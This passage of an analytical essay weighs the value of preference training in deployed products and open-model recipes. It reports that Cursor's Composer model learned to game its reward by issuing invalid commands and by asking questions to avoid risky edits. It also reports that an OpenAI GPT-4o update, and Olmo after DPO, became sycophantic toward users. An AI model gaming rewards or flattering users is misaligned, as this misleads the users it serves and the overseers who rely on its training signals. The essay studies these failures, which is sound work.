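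Chai took its labels from what users did, such as whether they kept talking after a reply or pressed a button to get a different one, instead of paying people to rate replies. Irvine and colleagues trained three small reward models to predict these events and tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days, while another group had no reward model. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

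| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The best result is nearly seven times its margin of error, so it is probably not due to luck. But Irvine and colleagues report only relative changes, and a 30% gain can be small in absolute terms. If their margins are standard errors and each group had the stated minimum of 10,000 users, then on day 30 at most about 13% of users without a reward model were active, and at most about 17% of users with the best one.

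Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Even behaviour recorded from real users can therefore be a poor guide to whether they come back, and a company that chose by conversation length would have picked the worst of the three for retention.

Irvine and colleagues also tested Pygmalion, a different supervised version of GPT-J, which helps show whether better fine-tuning can replace preference data. Switching to Pygmalion lengthened conversations by 16%, adding a reward model to the original chatbot lengthened them by 37%, and doing both lengthened them by 54%. The two gains added up almost exactly, so the reward model improved something that the better fine-tuning had not. However, this comparison covers only one alternative model and measures conversation length.

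Another of Chai's experiments fits the suggestion, made in the argument over Christiano's post, that preference data mainly helps a model avoid bad answers. Users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Users seem to have cared more about avoiding poor replies than about getting excellent ones.

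The paper is a rough draft with "X%" in place of several numbers, and most of its writers worked for Chai, the company whose product they were testing. It is still useful because Chai improved GPT-J, a much weaker model than those OpenAI was selling in 2022, using a reward model with only 124 million parameters. A small company could have done this before ChatGPT without solving the problems that made reinforcement learning hard.

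### Meta's advertising text

Meta's trial comes closest to comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning in a working product. Facebook advertisers can enter an ad's text and ask a language model for variations. Meta launched this tool in November 2023 with a model trained by SFT, then tried to improve the tool by training a model on data about which ads people had clicked.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used records of advertisers who had run several human-written texts with the same picture and audience. The records yielded about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text. Thousands of Facebook users had seen each text, and the one with the higher click rate counted as preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then used PPO to train a language model,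 AdLlama, to write text that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model was weak. In pairs of texts it hadn't seen before, it picked the one with more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training too long against its scores produced irrelevant and repetitive text, and Jiang and colleagues had to add a penalty for length. They used a second reward model and some human judgments to choose a version of the language model from before the quality fell.

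The trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest an improved version of the supervised model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate about 6.7% higher, a rise from 3.1% to 3.3% of views. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the increase, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be negligible or about twice the estimate.

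The 6.7% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. The unadjusted click rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of 13%. Jiang and colleagues use the lower figure as their main result, which is the more careful choice.

The effect on advertisers' own behaviour is more certain. Those with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 for the others, a difference almost six times its standard error. Both groups created about the same number of advertisements. Advertisers didn't have to use any of the suggestions, so they evidently liked AdLlama's better. Some of the extra clicks may have come from the larger number of variations, because Facebook shows the best-performing ones more often.

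The trial's design limits what it can show about SFT in two ways. First, the supervised model learned from rewrites of existing advertisements that nobody had selected for their clicks. Some were written by contractors and some by a larger language model given instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". AdLlama had learned from millions of results, so it had better information as well as a different training method. Second, the trial didn't include a supervised model trained only on the texts with the highest click rates, a form of rated-sample tuning that might have recovered much of the gain.

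The other limitation is that both models started from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained on more than a million human comparisons. The trial therefore measured what a further, specialised round of preference training added to a narrow tool. It can't show how well the tool would have worked without any preference data.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, as GitHub Copilot does, and records whether the programmer accepts it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trained its model on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

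$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's model gains by making a suggestion when its chance of being right is above 25% and by staying silent when the chance is lower. SFT has trouble teaching this because the right moment to stay silent depends on the model's own chance of being right. Cursor released new versions to users within two hours and trained on their reactions, so the data always came from the latest model or one close to it.

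According to Jain, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. If they had been accepting 25 of every 100 suggestions and ignoring 75, they would now accept about 25 and ignore 54.

A company could get some of this without reinforcement learning. Jain mentions that Copilot in 2022 used a simple separate model to hide suggestions that users seemed unlikely to want. Cursor compared its new model with its previous one, not with a filtered version of that previous model. Jain gives no sample size or margin of error and doesn't say whether Cursor assigned users at random.

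Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of value. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first aimed to maximise Copilot's acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub later began measuring how much accepted code stayed in the file. Cursor's model didn't gain its advantage by making more suggestions, and its full reward accounted for their size, but the published figures don't show whether programmers finished their work faster.

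In March 2026, Cursor published a trial with a measure closer to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. The new version also responded about 10% faster, which may explain part of the improvement, since adding a one-second delay at Chai had shortened conversations by 3%.

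Composer also learned to earn reward without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the rewards both times. Continuous training on customers' behaviour therefore requires ongoing supervision, which the percentage gains don't account for.

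### Larger systems in 2026

Two more reports from March 2026 cover much larger audiences but give less evidence about preference training by itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new models in seven-day trials, and seven increased engagement. If each model had been equally likely to help or hurt, seven or more would have helped only 3.5% of the time. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

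Each generation combined new data, SFT and reinforcement learning, so the gains can't be credited to any one of them. The trials were also short. At Chai, the gain in retention grew with the logarithm of the number of days. If it started near zero on the first day, a seven-day trial would have measured the best reward model's gain as about 17% instead of 30%. A short trial could also overstate the gain if users enjoyed a chatbot for a week but tired of it within a month.

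*AIGQ* (2026) is unusual because it measures sales. It describes a language model that suggests searches to shoppers on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a 30-day trial, the new system as a whole raised the value of goods sold by 10.7% and the share of users who returned within seven days by 3.7%. A separate ten-day trial compared the system with daily reinforcement learning updates, based on users' clicks, to the same system without them. The updates consistently raised click rates, but this shows the value of keeping a model current more than the value of preference training.

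### When approval and quality parted

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update did well in trials, but the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used in reinforcement learning.

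OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that training maximises

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. For a question about a bad business idea, say the main signal scores an honest answer 0.1 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.3. The two answers tie when $0.1(1-w) = 0.3w$, or $w = 25\%$. Below that weight, training favours honesty, and above it, flattery. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though the main signal still prefers the honest answer.

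The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company had tested several candidates on users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose HH based on the user results.

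OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and users quickly complained about the flattery. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its developer forum, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

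Some developers had already seen this risk. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to an answer with a heart. Over ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, and hearts also correlated with long-term retention. Yet the paper warns against using this score alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

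HH was online too briefly to show whether flattery would have kept people coming back for months. The longer history of GPT-4o suggests that it might have. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons made by ChatGPT users, and that people at the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The March version that replaced HH was also sycophantic, according to both newspapers, but OpenAI kept it as the default until August.

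GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and was less validating. Many users objected, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for people paying at least $20 a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. But by January 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI retired it the next month. Some people were deeply attached to GPT-4o, but most didn't seek it out once it was no longer the default.

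OpenAI had other reasons to give it up. A judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing by ChatGPT users, and officials said in internal meetings that they had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. An A/B test would be unlikely to reveal this kind of harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, whether or not the chatbot had contributed. At that rate, a trial group of 10,000 would include about seven such people. If a new model raised the rate by a tenth, the average would be 7.7, too small a difference to detect. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean 56,000 more people.

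OpenAI had to withdraw HH partly because the preference training had worked. This casts some doubt on the gains at Chai and in Meta's social chatbots, since those companies also trained their models to hold people's attention. Ad clicks and code edits that users keep are safer measures, because the user wants something specific and soon finds out whether the model helped.

### What a 6.7% gain is worth

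Meta's click rates can be turned into money with a few assumptions. Suppose an advertiser buys a million views for a fixed price of $10,000, 2% of the people who click buy something, and each purchase brings in $30 after the cost of the goods. The advertiser's profit is

$$\text{profit} = n\,k\,b\,m - C$$

where $n$ is the number of views, $k$ the click rate, $b$ the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, $m$ the income per purchase and $C$ the cost of the views.

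At the supervised model's click rate of 3.1%, the advertiser gets 31,000 clicks, 620 purchases and $18,600 of income, which leaves a profit of $8,600. A 6.7% higher click rate brings 33,077 clicks, about 662 purchases and $19,846 of income. Profit grows by 14% to $9,846, more than twice the gain in clicks, because the cost stays the same. If the advertiser paid for each click instead, costs would rise too and profit would grow by only 6.7%.

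The confidence interval for clicks puts the extra $1,246 between about $120 and $2,450. The figure also depends on the new clicks being as likely to lead to purchases as the old ones. Livelier text may attract curious people who don't want the product, and Jiang and colleagues measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear result. Across all of Facebook, though, even the low estimate could cover the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model.

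### Selling at all and selling more

In this example, the advertiser makes money with either model. Using the better one would turn a loss into a profit only if the views cost between $18,600 and $19,846. For a one-off sale like this, a gain of a few percent makes that difference only when the product was already close to breaking even.

Subscriptions are more sensitive. If a customer pays $20 a month and a share $q$ of customers stays from each month to the next, the average customer pays $20/(1-q)$ in total. That is $100 when $q$ is 80% and about $118 when it is 83%. A company that spends $110 on advertising to win each customer would lose money at 80% and make money at 83%. Even the most popular chatbot loses subscribers, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes the rate of loss as a continuing challenge for OpenAI. So if preference training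 raised monthly retention by even a few percentage points, it could decide whether some chatbots were viable businesses.

The trials don't show how often this happens, because a company can run one only on a product that already has users. Chai had enough people using a chatbot with no reward model to form a comparison group of 10,000. At Meta, about 26% of the advertisers in the trial had already made an advertisement with the supervised tool in the few months since its launch. Both products attracted customers before the preference training that the trials tested, which supports the claim for narrow tools and entertainment. But a company would not have run such a trial on a general assistant it considered too unreliable to release, so the trials may leave out the cases where preference training mattered most.

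Competition can also make a small improvement decisive, because a chatbot that people would pay for if it were the only one may lose most of its customers to a slightly better rival at the same price. This would greatly affect each company's sales, but it would matter less to how early the industry appeared, since without preference training every company would be selling the slightly worse product.

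## 2024 to 2026: what each training stage adds in current assistants

A live trial can show that one product beats another, but it rarely shows which part of the training was responsible. A few developers of open models help by publishing test scores after every training stage. From the Allen Institute for AI, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) starts from base models that the institute trained itself. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes putting an open base model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages. Companies with the most successful models reveal much less about their training, so these open models are the best available guide.

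### A current recipe

The institute trained the larger Olmo 3 base model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. It then continued with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve maths, code and general knowledge. It deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in this mix, so the base model had been trained on parts of an assistant's job before tuning began.

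The institute tuned the model in three stages: SFT on more than two million examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning with mostly automatic checks. It made two versions, Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

Other developers change the order or leave a stage out. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put preference training after the automatic checks in *Apertus 1.5*, an open model from a project led by Swiss research institutions. Chang and colleagues used the same order. The developers of Mellum 2 skipped RLHF. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every prompt in their training data, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have obscured the useful signal.

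### Preference training without reinforcement learning

The Olmo, Tülu and Apertus teams did their preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO starts from the formula for the model that perfect RLHF would produce. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) turns that formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

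$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

A reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the gap into that loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

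where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. At the start the model is identical to the SFT model, both ratios are one, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The loss falls to 0.49. It would fall just as far if the preferred answer stayed as likely as before and the rejected one became a hundred times less likely. DPO can therefore work mainly by suppressing bad answers, which SFT can't do directly.

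*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name and reports that it matched or outperformed PPO with almost no hyperparameter tuning. If so, developers could have had most of the benefit of preference data without reinforcement learning. But the method appeared six months after ChatGPT, and its derivation starts from RLHF's objective, so researchers who had never seen RLHF might have taken much longer to find it.

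### Rewards from automatic checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and colleagues named, a program replaces the reward model. When the language model attempts a maths problem, the program compares the result with the known answer and gives a fixed reward if they match. The program checks code by running tests, and it checks an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs" by counting the paragraphs.

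Developers usually sample a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If four of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets $+0.75$ and each wrong one $-0.25$, and training makes answers more or less likely accordingly. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. With a chance $p$ of success per attempt, the share of prompts that teach the model something is

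$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1% and 97% when $p$ is 20%. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason SFT usually comes first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a search model that produced only malformed queries before SFT, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward never changed.

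### Scores after each stage

Each cell in the table gives the score after SFT, then the change from DPO, then the change from reinforcement learning. Test settings differed between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so the changes are more comparable than the scores.

| Test | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) | 26.3, +23.3, +0.2 | 42.2, +27.5, −9.9 | 69.1, +9.5, −9.5 |
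| Instruction following (IFEval) | 82.1, +0.5, +0.6 | 87.7, −0.4, +1.5 | 83.9, −3.3, +13.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 53.7, +8.6, +0.7 | 74.4, +12.2, +6.8 | 95.6, +0.3, +0.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | – | 8.2, +15.1, +34.6 | 66.2, +4.5, +7.4 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 87.3, +1.1, −0.4 | 80.8, +4.9, +1.0 | 90.0, +1.6, −0.1 |
| Harder code (LiveCodeBench) | – | 35.4, +14.2, +5.1 | 75.8, +6.1, +1.4 |
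| Safety | 94.4, −5.4, −0.7 | 92.1, −3.2, +0.6 | 64.8, +0.5, +18.3 |

Preference training helped most with chat. DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by the equivalent of 176 Elo points for Tülu 3 and 199 for Olmo 3.1 Instruct. InstructGPT's lead over OpenAI's SFT model in 2022 was also 176 points. The exact match is a coincidence, since AlpacaEval, unlike the 2022 comparison, uses a language model as its judge and corrects for the length of answers. But preference training still improves chat by about as much as it did in 2022, even though developers now do SFT on far more examples than OpenAI had.

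Reinforcement learning then lowered both Olmo models' chat scores by about ten points, returning Think to its score after SFT. When Ettinger and colleagues rewarded a smaller model only for following instructions precisely, its chat score fell as its instruction score rose. Adding chat prompts, with a language model scoring the answers, prevented the drop in chat score in the smaller model but evidently not in the larger one.

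The safety scores don't fit the earlier finding that RLHF's clearest advantage is in avoiding harmful answers. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.1 Instruct were both safest after SFT, and DPO made them slightly less safe. Their SFT data explain much of this. About 111,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 SFT prompts concerned safety or requests that a model should decline, whereas LIMA had 13 refusals. With that many examples, SFT can evidently teach a model to refuse. Think's 18-point gain from reinforcement learning is harder to explain, because none of the datasets listed for that stage is about safety.

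Ettinger and colleagues also tested what happens if a developer leaves a stage out. They averaged ten tests for the 7-billion-parameter Think model:

| | No reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

Skipping DPO lowered scores by about two points, with or without reinforcement learning. The loss is modest, although each figure comes from a single run. None of the ten tests measures chat, where DPO makes the most difference.

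### Preference pairs that nobody judged

DPO's gains in maths are surprising, because RLHF did little for InstructGPT on questions with a right answer. The type of preference data may explain the difference. For most of Olmo 3's pairs, the institute had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one write the rejected answer, without anyone comparing the two. It assumed the larger model would usually do better.

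Ettinger and colleagues used these pairs to compare imitation with preference training on the same answers. Their starting model averaged 70.3. More SFT on the large Qwen model's answers lowered the average to 64.5, although the Qwen model itself scored 83.2. DPO on the same answers, paired with the small model's, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. They suspect that the earlier SFT data had been better than the new answers, so the model had nothing left to gain from copying them but could still learn from how they differed from worse ones.

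This result is evidence against the idea that SFT can do anything preference training can. It also suggests that preference training depends less on human feedback. OpenAI had GPT-3 models of several sizes in 2022 and could have produced such pairs without paying labelers, if anyone had known it would help.

### Teachers at every stage

Other models supplied data for almost every stage of these recipes. For Tülu 3's SFT stage, GPT-4o wrote maths problems and solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as the teachers for Olmo 3 Think, and several GPT models as sources for Instruct. Chang and colleagues took nine million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, many with answers from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. For RLHF, they used an open reward model built on a Qwen model and collected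 no new human judgments.

Automatic checks don't need a teacher, but developers mostly apply them to models that have already learned from one. For general chat, which made up about 20% of the prompts in Think's reinforcement learning data and 29% of those in Instruct's, a Qwen model scored the answers instead. These scores are also preference data, so the stage named after verifiable rewards still includes some preference training.

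The stages also feed into one another. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful attempts from early reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data. A good score after SFT can therefore be partly due to reinforcement learning.

A company can now make a small model by distillation alone, provided a stronger model already exists. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter model that Ettinger and colleagues used for comparison, comes from a project that used only SFT. It scored 94.5 on MATH, about the same as the finished Olmo 3 Think model of that size (95.1). It scored much lower than Olmo on chat (24.0 against 52.1) and safety (31.6 against 70.7). But Olmo had already reached 43.9 on chat and 65.8 on safety after SFT, so the choice of SFT examples probably explains more of the difference than preference training does, although the two projects used different base models.

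### What coding agents owe to each stage

Many customers now pay for coding agents, which edit files and run commands until a programming task is finished. Tests can score this work, so verifiable rewards should matter more for it than preferences. The results from Chang and colleagues are useful here because they trained one skill at a time. The table shows one or two of the tests that each stage after SFT targeted.

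| Stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Science questions (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Retail customer service (Tau2) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Hard requests (Arena-Hard v2) | 83.1 | 89.1 |
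| RLHF | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

RLHF greatly improved the model's writing but hardly affected its other skills. Scores on the maths and instruction-following tests that Chang and colleagues monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. They found that their reward model couldn't reliably judge agents' work, so they left prompts for agent tasks out of RLHF. Training against automatic tests had already raised the model's LiveCodeBench score by seven points. This supports the view that RLHF contributes little to coding products.

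However, verifiable rewards added little to the coding agent, which already had most of its ability. The stage devoted to it raised its score on fixing software bugs by only 2.2 points, and the finished model's score was back at 65.6. Recorded coding-agent sessions made up about a fifth of the tokens in the SFT stage, and the model may have learned more from these than from its own attempts. In both Olmo models, DPO improved LiveCodeBench scores more than reinforcement learning did.

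Distillation makes these results hard to interpret, because a teacher model may have learned its skills from verifiable rewards. DeepSeek, for example, used reinforcement learning to draw reasoning out of a base model. If student models then learn to copy that reasoning through SFT, their scores count the gain as coming from SFT. Cursor still uses preferences to train its commercial coding agent, in the form of customers' reactions. Verifiable rewards probably matter more than preferences for the best agents, but the open models don't prove it, and the best agents' developers don't publish scores by stage.

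RLHF may also have sped up this later work for reasons unrelated to chatbot sales. Training with verifiable rewards keeps RLHF's basic procedure but replaces the reward model with a program, so a laboratory that had RLHF working in 2022 already had some of the software and some people who knew how such training fails. Chang and colleagues ran RLHF and their other reinforcement learning stages on the same software, but Ettinger and colleagues had to rebuild much of theirs to handle very long answers, and made it about four times faster. Reinforcement learning specialists such as Schulman already had the relevant skills before they worked on language models. A head start of some months seems plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Christiano and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT don't include it.

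### What developers still use preferences for

*What Broke & Why* says that preference training shapes "taste well and correctness poorly", and that developers often skip it for reasoning models and agents. Chang and colleagues give similar reasons for keeping RLHF. Their model's answers had grown longer during SFT and reinforcement learning without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content. They wanted RLHF to make the final answers concise, helpful and harmless.

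They ran it last to give the model less time to learn to exploit the reward model. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order, with three stages that use almost entirely verifiable rewards before a final stage for chat, style and instruction following.

Ettinger and colleagues used preference training both to improve reasoning and to shorten Instruct's answers. Their unfiltered preference data favoured long answers, as human raters had in 2023, so they removed chat pairs in which the two answers differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model did worse on maths tests at first, but the staff almost always preferred it, and after reinforcement learning it scored higher than a wordier version.

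Xu and colleagues also treat the final stages as a way to apply a published charter of principles. Most such principles can't be checked automatically, so it will be hard to apply them without preferences or some other judgment of answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes SFT as making good behaviour available and preference training as changing how often the model produces it, which matches the theory of RLHF. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this process is ongoing in commercial systems because companies keep updating their preference data, reward models and safety policies.

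Preference training still has side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users, and that reinforcement learning didn't undo the increase. Preference pairs chosen by model size increased sycophancy more than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Nobody had rewarded flattery in Olmo's case, whereas OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had learned partly from users' ratings.

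### Why SFT's success today says little about 2022

The SFT stage in 2026 is much larger than OpenAI's was. Chang and colleagues used nearly 700 times as many examples as OpenAI. SFT was also the most expensive stage they could account for, whereas OpenAI had used far more computing for RLHF than for SFT. ZAYA1-8B's developers used 660 billion tokens for SFT, over three times as much text as Meta had used to train BlenderBot 3's base model.

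Base models have changed as well. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an Olmo 3 base model without SFT, and its maths scores rose sharply within a few hundred steps. An earlier version with too little reasoning in its midtraining data didn't learn to check its work or backtrack. By contrast, the LLaMA base model that went straight to RLHF in 2023 got worse at language. The rewards were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is consistent with the view that models now learn in midtraining some of what they used to learn in tuning.

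GPT-3 had no such preparation. Its training data also predated ChatGPT, whereas newer web text includes many conversations with chatbots trained with RLHF. A developer who gets a good assistant from SFT today therefore relies on better base models, millions of examples and stronger teachers, none of which OpenAI had in 2022.

Verifiable rewards might have worked earlier, at least for code. GPT-3 solved none of Chen and colleagues' programming problems in 2021, so it would have had almost no successes to learn from. Codex succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning with unit tests. With enough problems and tests, OpenAI could perhaps have rewarded Codex for the correct programs it wrote. This could have improved a coding assistant without preference data, but it would not have taught a chatbot to write a tactful email.
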